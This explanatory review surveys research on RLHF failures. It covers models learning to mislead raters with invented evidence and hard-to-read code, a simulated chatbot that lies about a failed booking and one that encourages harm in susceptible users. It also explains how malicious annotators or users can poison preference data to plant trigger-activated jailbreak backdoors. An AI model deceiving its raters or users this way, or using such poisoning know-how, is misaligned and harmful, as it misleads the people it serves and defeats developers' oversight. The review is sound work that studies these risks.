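An annotator who wants the truth can still reward a falsehood if it is convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often this happens, using real people and tasks with known answers.

In one task, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on the judgements of people who assessed such arguments with no time limit. In the second task, a coding model wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. They had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own,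 so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the model's answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments. Neither group knew which version of the model had written each answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
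|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. With the reward from untimed judgements, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

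Training had changed the models in ways that made their errors harder to catch with the usual checks. Before training, the question-answering model might argue for one answer and end up defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented plausible evidence, including statistics. The coding model wrote programs that were hard to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The version from before training passed 58.3%, but the students had more easily recognised it as wrong.

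Wen and colleagues also trained models to be rewarded for correctness itself. These models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. The fault was therefore in the original reward, which reflected what looks right to a person in a hurry. In iterated RLHF the damage could compound, because people who accept 65 of every 100 wrong answers would supply the labels for the next round. But the models were small, and the programming experiment used a stand-in for human labels.

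### Harm aimed at the most susceptible users

Annotators usually know nothing about the user, and the policy has no information about the annotators. When a developer trains on user feedback, however, the user in the conversation also votes, so the policy can adapt to that person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the possible consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used one language model to play the users and trained another, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, on the resulting upvotes and downvotes in repeated rounds of KTO.

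In one experiment, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs again. When every user upvoted encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them, although it started as a safety-trained model that hardly ever did so.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. Encouraging everyone would now lose far more votes than it gained, but a policy that can tell the two groups apart can win votes from both. The users' descriptions of themselves contained clues, such as being gullible or depending heavily on the chatbot. After training, the policy encouraged the susceptible users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the groups.

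Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by the clues about the user.

The first of two remedies mixed ordinary human preference data about safety into each round of training. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training set. Scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

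The second was a veto by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed any conversation it judged harmful before training, regardless of the user's vote. The veto often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was best throughout. In another setting, a chatbot that booked travel had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the veto in place, it stopped lying and instead began discouraging users from taking the trip, so that the failure would not come up. GPT-4o-mini often missed this. In the therapy setting, it recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned from the borderline ones that got through.

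The study's main weakness is its use of simulated users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward harm, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. It is unknown how many real users would upvote harmful answers, but the experiment shows that if a small group does, an average over all users will not reveal it.

### How often annotators disagree

Annotators disagree with each other even when they are not being flattered or fooled. In their survey of RLHF, Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three projects. Some of these rates measure agreement among annotators, and others measure agreement between annotators and researchers.

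A rough model translates agreement into errors. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and every annotator independently picks it with probability $q$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured for InstructGPT gives

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726, \qquad q \approx 0.84$$

On these assumptions, about one honest label in six favours the worse answer. Random errors like these shrink the reward gap but don't reverse it. The better answer still wins 84% of the time, and its score settles about 1.6 points above the other's.

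Much disagreement between annotators isn't random, however, because they differ in knowledge and values. Standard reward models treat these differences as noise, so the majority's preference wins. Suppose one type of answer is always worth 1 to people and another is worth 10, but annotators recognise the second type's value only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it 0. Casper and colleagues point out that comparisons will favour the first type by 60 to 40, even though the annotators' average rating of the second is four times as high. Annotators can also make the same mistake, in which case asking a second annotator won't reveal it.

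This disagreement makes an attack harder to detect. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, 2,000 of them on one topic, and someone reverses half of those 2,000 at random. Right and wrong labels on that topic now balance, so the reward model learns nothing about it, but the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset rises only from 16.4% to 17.1%. An auditor who checked 1,000 random labels, and always knew the right answer, would expect to find 171 errors instead of the normal 164, and chance alone moves that count by about 12 either way. In a sample of 100 labels on the affected topic, the 50 or so errors would be obvious, but the auditor would need to know which topic to check.

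False labels that favour what people already like are harder still to find. If an attacker wants a model to endorse a false but comfortable belief, a second annotator may well agree with the false label. Visitors to Chatbot Arena leaned towards answers that backed users' invalid moral claims, so comparing each vote there with the majority would tend to clear such labels and flag the honest ones. It would also tend to miss users who deliberately vote for bad answers that others enjoy. In 2023, Casper and colleagues listed poisoning by a single annotator among the solvable problems, but noted that nobody yet knew how feasible such poisoning was.

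### Do better raters catch more?

Expert testers can catch some of what other checks miss. OpenAI's sensed a problem with GPT-4o that the offline tests and the user trial had both missed, although they did not identify it. More time also helps. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, while readers with three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF.

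But a policy can misbehave even when its raters are careful. One of the two reward models in that task had learned from untimed judgements, and the policy trained on it still became much better at passing off wrong answers as correct. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time to check them.

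Researchers have also tried giving raters AI help, such as a model that criticises an answer, writes tests for a program or argues the opposing case. Wen and colleagues consider this promising, but noted in 2024 that most of these methods had not been tested on the subtle, misleading errors that unaided raters miss.

Changing the instructions may reduce sycophancy with less effort. Without retraining Claude 2's reward model, Sharma and colleagues began each conversation it scored with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. It had evidently learned something about truth from its labels, and gave truth more weight when the user had asked for it.

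## How does a malicious annotator plant a hidden backdoor?

Honest annotators reward flattery and miss errors unintentionally, and the resulting faults affect everyone who uses the model. A dishonest annotator can aim for a fault that appears only in certain prompts. Rando and Tramèr tested whether such an annotator could produce a model that obeys any harmful request containing a secret trigger and refuses the rest. They call this a universal jailbreak backdoor. A jailbreak gets a safety-trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and finding one usually takes trial and error. With the backdoor, anyone who knew the trigger could use it like a password. Earlier backdoors in language models had narrower aims, such as producing a negative tone whenever a certain name came up.

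The attacker in this study is a paid annotator. He writes harmful requests and adds the trigger to them. The model, which has not yet had its safety training, returns two answers, and he marks the more harmful one as better. For the backdoor to work, his false labels must first corrupt the reward model, and the effect must then persist through PPO, where he labels nothing.

Collecting new human labels would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the malicious annotator using the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset. Bai and colleagues had collected this data by asking annotators to provoke the model into harmful replies, for example by requesting help with a bank robbery, so a harmful prompt in it would not look suspicious. Rando and Tramèr added the trigger to the prompts in a random share of the conversations and reversed the labels for those conversations. They used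 Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, both as reward models and as policies.

### What the reward model learned

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model twice on about 2,200 held-out conversations, first as written and then with the trigger added to every prompt. Accuracy is the share of conversations in which the safe answer scored higher than the harmful one. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter model:

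| Poisoning rate | Poisoned conversations | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

The paper's text once gives the lowest rate as 0.05%, which is a misprint. 212 conversations are 0.5% of the data, and the paper's results table has the correct figure.

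The poison did no visible damage on ordinary prompts, so a developer who tested the reward model in the usual way would have found nothing wrong. On triggered prompts, 212 conversations were enough to push accuracy below one half, which means the reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one more often than not. If a model that is right 73.3% of the time were perfectly reversed, it would be right 26.7% of the time. The reversal was almost complete at a poisoning rate of 5%, and doubling the rate lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

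The larger reward model was no safer. Its accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 76.3% to 45.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and to 28.7% at 5%. Six other triggers worked about as well as the first.

Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, but PPO uses the scores themselves, so the size of the gap also matters. Rando and Tramèr found that as the poisoning rate rose, the reversal spread to pairs with wider gaps, eventually including those where the reward model had favored the safe answer most strongly.

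### How so few labels can reverse a preference

Take again the two answers A and B, where 80% of people prefer A and the reward gap is 1.39. Suppose an attacker reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

$$p' = 0.8\,(1-\varepsilon) + 0.2\,\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this is 77%, and the gap shrinks slightly, to $\ln(0.77/0.23) \approx 1.21$, so the reward model still ranks A above B. To bring the gap to zero in this way, the attacker would have to reverse half of all labels.

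Experiments with random flips are consistent with this. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The gap between the scores shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports the same tolerance on several other datasets, where the flips also reduced the reward model's confidence.

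Random flips still do some harm to the policy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that performance fell with every increase in noise. When less than 30% of labels were wrong, however, ten more percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, training still improved the model overall.

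If the attacker flips the same number of labels, but only on prompts that contain his trigger, the result is different. He supplies every label on those prompts, because no honest annotator has typed the trigger. The split there changes from 80 to 20 to 20 to 80, and the gap goes from 1.39 to −1.39. The gap stays at 1.39 on all other prompts because he hasn't changed their labels.

Over the whole dataset, the share of labels that favour the better answer is $0.95 \times 80\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 77\%$, the same as with the random flips. An auditor who only counted wrong labels could not tell the two datasets apart, although the random flips make the reward model slightly less confident and the malicious ones give it a backdoor.

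A toy reward model shows why ordinary accuracy holds. Let $h(y)$ measure how harmless an answer is, and let $t$ be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r(x,y) = w\,h(y) + v\,t\,h(y)$$

The ordinary labels determine $w$. On triggered prompts, harmlessness has weight $w + v$, and the attacker's labels push that sum towards $-w$. Since $v$ affects the scores of triggered prompts only, making it strongly negative leaves the other scores unchanged.

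The reward model can't simply learn that the trigger itself is good or bad, because the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, and any amount the trigger adds to both scores cancels out. The model has to learn that the trigger changes how harmfulness affects the score. In practice, a reward model doesn't fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, and at the lowest poisoning rate it had to learn the exception from 212 conversations while about 42,000 others showed the opposite pattern. This is probably why the 212 conversations lowered accuracy only to 42.5%, not to 27%.

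### Why the policy was harder to corrupt

Rando and Tramèr tested each policy on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger. They deleted the trigger before scoring the answers with an unpoisoned reward model, so any difference in score came from the answers themselves. In policies trained on clean data, adding the trigger made no difference.

After a single PPO pass, the backdoor appeared in policies of both sizes at a poisoning rate of 5%, and it was stronger at 10%. It did not appear at 4%, even though the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts had already fallen to 30.4%, close to its value at 5%. Reversing the reward model's preferences on triggered prompts is evidently not enough to plant the backdoor in the policy. When a test prompt containing the trigger asked whether to run over a person blocking the user's car, the 13-billion-parameter policy trained at 4% replied "Sorry,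 what was that?", while the one trained at 5% answered yes.

PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, and a policy that almost always refuses will rarely write the harmful answers that the corrupted reward model would score highly. Suppose the policy initially complies with 2% of triggered requests. In one pass over about 42,500 prompts, a poisoning rate of 0.5% gives it roughly four chances to earn a reward for complying, and a rate of 5% gives it about 43. The reward model also rewards it for staying harmless on more than 40,000 ordinary prompts, and this training affects its answers to triggered prompts as well.

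Rando and Tramèr similarly explain that more poisoned data makes the reward model more confident and puts more triggered prompts into PPO training, where the policy can learn how much reward they bring.

An attack with a different aim supports this account. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a named company or group without a trigger. They used best-of-$n$ sampling instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers to every prompt, then trained on the highest-scoring one. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted answers became more common from round to round and reached at least 10%.

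Attacks always succeeded when the starting policy already gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted more than 5.3% of the time. With one exception, attacks succeeded only when the reward model was also corrupted enough to prefer poisoned answers to good ordinary ones at least 82.8% of the time. These thresholds come from only 24 cases and one policy, so the exact numbers mean little elsewhere, but they fit the idea that the policy must both produce the behaviour by chance and receive a clear reward for it.

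Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it has to tolerate disagreement among honest annotators. That would explain why it tolerates randomly flipped labels. But their reward models readily learned the reversed labels, so this doesn't explain why the policy failed to follow them.

Rando and Tramèr then tried several changes at a poisoning rate of 3%, at which a single PPO pass had failed. With a second pass the attack succeeded, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. Two passes at 3% train the policy on about 2,550 triggered prompts, while one pass at 5% uses only 2,130, so the number of triggered prompts can't be the deciding factor. They conclude that the poisoning rate matters more. A second pass repeats the ordinary prompts too, so the proportion of triggered prompts stays the same. The reward model at 3% had also reversed its ranking less completely.

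The attack also succeeded at a 3% poisoning rate when all the poisoned conversations were about murder. The backdoor then worked well for requests about murder and poorly for others. An attacker who targets a single topic can therefore succeed with fewer false labels.

Training the policy to be helpful as well as harmless made no difference. Rando and Tramèr had suspected that a policy trained only to be harmless might learn to refuse every request, which would have hidden the backdoor.

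### Why supervised training did not spread the backdoor

Rando and Tramèr also trained the smaller model using only supervised fine-tuning, on the same datasets with 5% and 10% poisoned data that had produced a backdoor under PPO. These models did not obey requests containing the trigger when the prompts and topics were new.

Supervised fine-tuning trains only on fixed examples, and what the model learned about the trigger did not generalise far beyond them. PPO also trains the policy on answers no annotator has seen. Developers value RLHF because it can turn a limited number of labels into general behaviour, and in this case it also extended the attacker's preference to requests he had never written.

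Supervised fine-tuning is not safer in general, however. Rando and Tramèr cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant a narrow behaviour, such as a negative tone about a chosen name.

Even without a separate reward model, a model can learn to prefer an answer without learning to write it reliably. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with DPO on data that contained 10% poisoned pairs, in which the preferred answers expressed a negative view of AI. Both models learned to rate the poisoned answer as more likely than the rejected one in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs. But on new prompts, one model expressed a negative view of AI 30% of the time and the other 7%.

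### How much depends on the set-up

Rando and Tramèr describe the poisoning rates their attack needs as "likely impractical". Whether they are depends on the size of the workforce. In the small team that produced most of Anthropic's early data, one unusually productive annotator could have poisoned 5% of the data by falsifying all of his work. Poisoning 5% of Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 would mean falsifying about 71,000 of them.

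The experiment also depends on three conditions, which Rando and Tramèr acknowledge. The first, which favours the attacker, is that the prompts used to train the reward model are reused in PPO. Otherwise, PPO would never train the policy on a triggered prompt or reward it for answering one harmfully. Rando and Tramèr took this setup from Bai and colleagues, so it is realistic for at least one developer.

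They also assume that nobody checks the labels. Even a non-expert could see that a label preferring the more harmful answer is wrong. One such label could pass for an honest mistake, but a few thousand, all with the same odd addition to the prompt, would be much easier to notice.

The experiments also used an existing dataset. Its answers came from Anthropic's models, not the Llama models under attack, and Rando and Tramèr had to use the prompts already in it. In a live project, an annotator could try prompts on the current model, adapt his attack to it, and add more triggered prompts in every round. Rando and Tramèr say only that the attack might behave differently with data collected during training.

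The evidence that the backdoor is hard to notice is much better for the reward model than for the finished chatbot. Judged by their average score, the poisoned policies were as harmless as before on prompts without the trigger. But in the sample answers, both policies trained at 10% poisoning replied to such prompts with only three dots, which the reward model would not penalize as harmful but any tester would have noticed. The unpoisoned policies also gave poor replies, answering the question about the blocked car with "Sorry, what?" Rando and Tramèr admit that their training easily produced useless text, and suspect that repeated rounds of human feedback would have prevented some of it.

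The attack can also work with less than 5% of the data poisoned. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeated it with a fixed trigger and PPO on two small models, with two billion and three billion parameters. With only 1% of the data poisoned, both models gave harmful answers to about 62% of violent requests that contained the trigger.

The two results are not directly comparable. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent prompts, so their test is closer to Rando and Tramèr's narrow attack than to the universal one. They also used different models and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each answer was harmful, whereas Rando and Tramèr compared average reward scores. Dutta and colleagues' models also gave harmful answers to 23% or 24% of normal inputs, so the trigger probably accounts for only part of the 62%.

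### Attacks with other aims

An attacker may want something less blatant than help with crimes. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a method they call RankPoison to try to make a model write longer answers while staying harmless. Longer answers cost users more because developers commonly charge by the length of the output. The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* wants good or bad publicity for someone. Dutta and colleagues again seek harmful answers, but they want the backdoor to respond to a whole class of users, angry people with violent intentions, who need not know it exists.

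| Study | What the attacker does | Poisoning rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reverses existing labels | 5% | Answers longer than the clean model's on 73.1% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Adds new pairs, including answers he has written | 1% of one dataset, 4.6% of another | Success in 18 of 24 combinations of target and tone |
| Dutta and colleagues | Adds angry wording to prompts and reverses labels | 1% and 10% | An eight-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 71.7% and 85.6% of violent requests with new angry wording |

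Wang and colleagues' attack lengthened the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens. The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%, which a developer might not notice. A cruder method of choosing which labels to reverse lengthened the answers less and nearly doubled the share of harmful ones. The attack failed at a poisoning rate of 1% and needed about 3% to work. Further PPO passes strengthened it, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. But Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the entire dataset before choosing which labels to reverse, which few annotators could do.

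They also tried the attack with a trigger. It affected the policy even on prompts without the trigger, although the reward model hardly changed on those prompts. On triggered prompts, the reward model preferred the longer answer 64.8% of the time, up from 32.9%. The policy gave longer answers than the clean model on 70.2% of triggered prompts, but also on 54.4% of the others, and the share of harmful answers to those other prompts rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

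The most corrupted reward model also did not always produce the most corrupted policy. When Wang and colleagues varied how long they trained the reward model, the version with the strongest preference for long answers produced the policy that gave the shortest answers. An attacker who could test only the reward model would not know how well the attack had worked.

Baumgärtner and colleagues had the opposite problem, because some of their attacks worked too well. In ten of the twelve cases where the aim was praise, the policy mentioned the target favourably on at least 95% of test prompts, including prompts unrelated to it. Users would notice a chatbot that recommended the same soft drink in every answer. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases it appeared in no more than 3% of answers.

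They needed so little data partly because their attacker writes the answers as well as the labels, like the publisher of a public dataset. The supervised fine-tuning data also included the poisoned answers, so the policy already produced some of them before the reward model scored anything. Rando and Tramèr also left the poison in their fine-tuning data, but say their attack works without it.

Dutta and colleagues needed to make a backdoor respond to wording that had not appeared in training. They mostly used DPO, which they found slightly easier to poison than PPO. With 1% of the data poisoned, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests with unfamiliar angry wording. When the same share of the data was poisoned with a fixed trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of such requests, even though they did not contain the trigger. Either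 the fixed-trigger backdoor activated without its trigger, or the model already handled violent requests badly before it was poisoned.

When the model first refused a violent request, up to three angry follow-up messages overcame the refusal 75% of the time. People agreed with 98.5% of the 200 GPT-4.1 verdicts they checked on the model's answers, so the measurements are probably sound. But a language model wrote the angry messages, and it is unclear how close they are to what angry people write to a chatbot. If they are close, annotators who test a model with calm requests would miss the backdoor, and some users would trigger it by accident.

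## Can ordinary users change a model with their votes?

An ordinary user can choose prompts and vote on the replies, but can't write the replies. The user never sees the rest of the training data, and their votes are pooled with everyone else's.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons for considering these votes safe: honest votes should outweigh a few false ones, preference training seems to affect a model's tone and style more than its knowledge, and users can only react to text the model has already produced. The MIT researchers tested whether a user could still get a model to state false facts or write insecure code.

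### How a vote on one prompt affects others

Upvotes can make a false answer more likely only if the model already gives that answer some of the time. If it never does, the attacker has nothing to upvote, and if it always does, the answer can't become more likely.

A simple calculation shows what lies between these extremes. Suppose the policy answers a prompt falsely with probability $p$ and truthfully otherwise, and computes $p$ from an internal score $s$ as $p = \sigma(s)$. An upvote on the false answer pushes $\log p$ upwards, and the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $s$ is $1-p$. The attacker can cast this vote only in the share $p$ of attempts that produce the false answer, so the average push per attempt is

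$$p\,(1-p)$$

This push is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. When $p$ is 0.01, the push is only about 0.01, and the attacker needs about 25 times as many attempts for the same effect. Downvoting the true answer whenever it appears doubles the push. The calculation ignores KTO's baseline and everyone else's votes, but it explains why answers that a model gives only sometimes are the easiest to shift.

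Hillel and colleagues therefore used prompts that made the outcome uncertain. In a separate check, Zephyr-7B, the open model they mainly studied, gave the false answer in 68% of attempts. Qwen 2.5, another open model of about the same size, did so in 47%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 43%. They did not train GPT-5, but the check suggests that a much stronger model can also produce false answers for an attacker to upvote.

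The attacker wants to change the answers other people get to ordinary questions. His votes on his own prompts can affect those answers because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. If the policy scored an answer with a weighted sum of the prompt's features, adjusting the weights after one vote would change the score on any other prompt in proportion to the features the two prompts share. Language models are far more complicated, but a vote on one prompt still tends to affect similar ones.

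### What the votes changed

For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples. They took 1,800 of these from a public preference dataset to represent honest users. The other 200 simulated the attacker's votes, and one person could cast that many in a few days.

They tried to plant facts about invented animals, false financial news, and a security flaw in computer code. The flawed code doesn't check that it has connected to the genuine web service, which lets a third party intercept the data. The program still works, so its user may not notice.

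The researchers then tested the model on new questions without the attacker's special wording. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between the attacker's version and a sound one. In the open-ended tests, it wrote its own answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the poison had affected that answer. For code, the researchers also checked directly for the flaw.

| What the attacker wanted | Poisoned option chosen in multiple-choice tests | Result in open-ended tests |
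|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | The model kept to its earlier answers |
| Belief in false financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | The model kept to its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | Flaw present in 60% of answers |

The two figures for invented animals come from two versions of the attack, and the higher one, 65%, is from the version whose prompts more closely resembled the later test questions. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the false claim half the time, so 51% means that the votes removed the model's tendency to pick the true claim without making it clearly lean towards the false one. At 65%, the model leaned towards the false claim.

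In the news experiment, Zephyr-7B already chose the false headline about a third of the time before the attack. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the fact that small models tend to make things up when a financial question is ambiguous.

The code result matters most in practice, because people ask coding assistants to write whole programs and rarely to choose between two. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of the experiments.

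### Where the attack failed

The invented animals and the false news almost never appeared in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples and poisoned between 10% and 40% of each. Even after the largest of these attacks, with 2,000 poisoned examples, the model answered as it had before. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. No ordinary user supplies 5,000 votes or half of all the votes a developer collects.

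Hillel and colleagues expect that still more poison would close this gap, but their only evidence is the 16%. They offer a plausible reason why some attacks are harder than others. A model that writes code has been trained on both secure and insecure programs, so the poison only has to shift it slightly towards one kind. Getting a model to describe an invented animal as real means overriding what it has already learned. The attacks in *Best-of-Venom* also worked most reliably when the starting policy already showed some of the behaviour the attacker wanted.

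Another of their experiments shows how much the user's position limits him. They gave the attacker privileged access, which let him put false statements straight into the training data as upvoted answers to ordinary questions. With the same number of examples and the same 10% poisoning rate, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. KTO can evidently teach a model false facts, but the user had trouble because he could only get the false answer with his own artificial prompts, and the model mostly learned to give it in response to those.

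The effect was also much smaller under DPO. On the same data, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers. They don't make clear whether the 11% is the share of poisoned choices or the rise in that share. They call the result comparable to KTO's, but either way it is far below 51%. The study did not test PPO.

The revised abstract of *LLM Hypnosis*, a paper listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, claims that preference training can make "durable knowledge-level updates". The experiment with privileged access supports the claim that training can change a model's knowledge, but the evidence that an ordinary user can do this comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. The experiments also don't show that the updates are durable, because Hillel and colleagues trained each model on one batch of feedback and did not check whether later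 rounds of honest votes would reverse the change.

Hillel and colleagues also didn't attack a commercial system. They wrote or assembled the attacker's conversations themselves instead of collecting them from a live chatbot, and they trained small open models directly on the votes. A company may discard suspicious votes, limit how many it takes from each account, or combine votes with other reward signals, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. They acknowledge that they can't assess such safeguards. In their test, one vote in ten was false. Reaching that share on a service with hundreds of millions of users would take a great many accounts, but an attacker might need fewer if the number of false votes matters more than their share.

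### Poisoning through prompts or edited code

A user may not need to vote to change a model, because PPO also needs prompts, and for InstructGPT these came from OpenAI's customers. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines what someone could do by controlling only some of the prompts.

Their attack exploits mistakes that the reward model makes without any tampering. Some prompts lead a model to write toxic text that the reward model scores highly. If the attacker submits such prompts with a trigger, here a politician's name, PPO reinforces the toxic answers and the policy learns to associate them with the name. Chen and colleagues did not alter the labels or the reward model, although Entezami and Naseh describe the study as an attack on preference data.

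They needed few prompts. One of their training sets had 4,000, so poisoning 1% of it took 40, about as many as the average InstructGPT customer contributed. Ouyang and colleagues allowed up to 200 prompts from each account, so two accounts could have supplied 1% of InstructGPT's PPO prompts.

Chen and colleagues attacked the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and three smaller models built to imitate GPT-3. They then gave each model 700 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, with and without the trigger, and had a classifier score the toxicity of its replies from 0 to 1. These are the average scores for Llama 2 with the stronger of two ways of finding the prompts:

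| Poisoning rate | Toxicity without the trigger | Toxicity with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.139 | 0.217 |

Chen and colleagues report that at 1%, the trigger raised the toxicity score by 226.9%, more than tripling it. With the weaker method, the rise was 26.5%. Both figures compare the same poisoned model's replies with and without the trigger.

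In the table, the smallest amount of poisoned data had the largest effect, and fifty times as much had less effect. Either the attack somehow works best in small amounts, or the scores vary a good deal between training runs, in which case the 226.9% may be partly luck.

Even after training on everyday dialogues with no poison, the smallest model scored 0.125 without the politician's name and 0.222 with it, so a gap between the two scores doesn't prove that an attack has worked. There is stronger evidence of an attack working on the model with 2.7 billion parameters, which scored 0.056 on prompts with the name after clean training on those dialogues and 0.252 after poisoned training. For Llama 2, the table compares the poisoned versions only with the original model, not with one trained on clean prompts.

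The reward models were also much weaker than a commercial developer's. Chen and colleagues used small, ready-made classifiers that detect hate speech, toxic comments or negative sentiment, none of them trained on people's choices between answers. They concede that the attack depends on what the reward model fails to detect, and that a model such as ChatGPT might refuse many of the prompts. The study is good evidence that prompts alone can poison PPO training, but much weaker evidence of how toxic a current chatbot would become.

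Coding assistants can give their users more power than a chatbot does. Some record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, and some also keep the programmer's corrected version. When corrections are kept, an attacker can write the answer as well as the prompt, which gives him nearly as much power over the training data as the publisher of a preference dataset. In *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024), the researchers extended an open-source code-completion system to keep learning from such feedback, then planted backdoors in it with a small number of edited samples. The backdoored system suggested vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious software libraries. The researchers built the target system themselves, so they too did not show that an attack on a commercial assistant would succeed.

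### What has happened outside the laboratory

People have tried to corrupt systems that learn from the public. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay published a stream of offensive messages. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users.

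Microsoft did not explain how the attack on its chatbot Tay worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to repeat offensive phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. If so, Tay learned from the text people typed rather than from ratings of its answers, and the attackers could supply the exact words they wanted it to use. Users of a chatbot trained with RLHF can't do that by voting. Tay's users also saw the effect of their attack the same day, whereas votes have no effect on an RLHF-trained chatbot until the developer trains a new version, which leaves time to inspect the data and test the result.

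Spammers have attacked Gmail's spam filter, which is closer to a reward model. The filter learns partly from users who report that it has misjudged a message. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's experience with abuse, describes groups of spammers who reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say whether any weakened the filter.

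These label attacks on a working product aimed to move the boundary between good and bad in the attacker's favour, as did the false labels in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. But a spam filter classifies messages and doesn't write them, so there is no policy for the corrupted classifier to train. The spammers had an advantage over a chatbot's users because they wrote the messages they were voting on. They also had a clear financial motive, and Bursztein concludes that attackers will abuse any feedback mechanism.

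Chatbot Arena collects the kind of votes that RLHF uses. A visitor sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also used to train reward models on preference labels. A high rank is valuable publicity, so a developer or its supporters have a reason to cheat.

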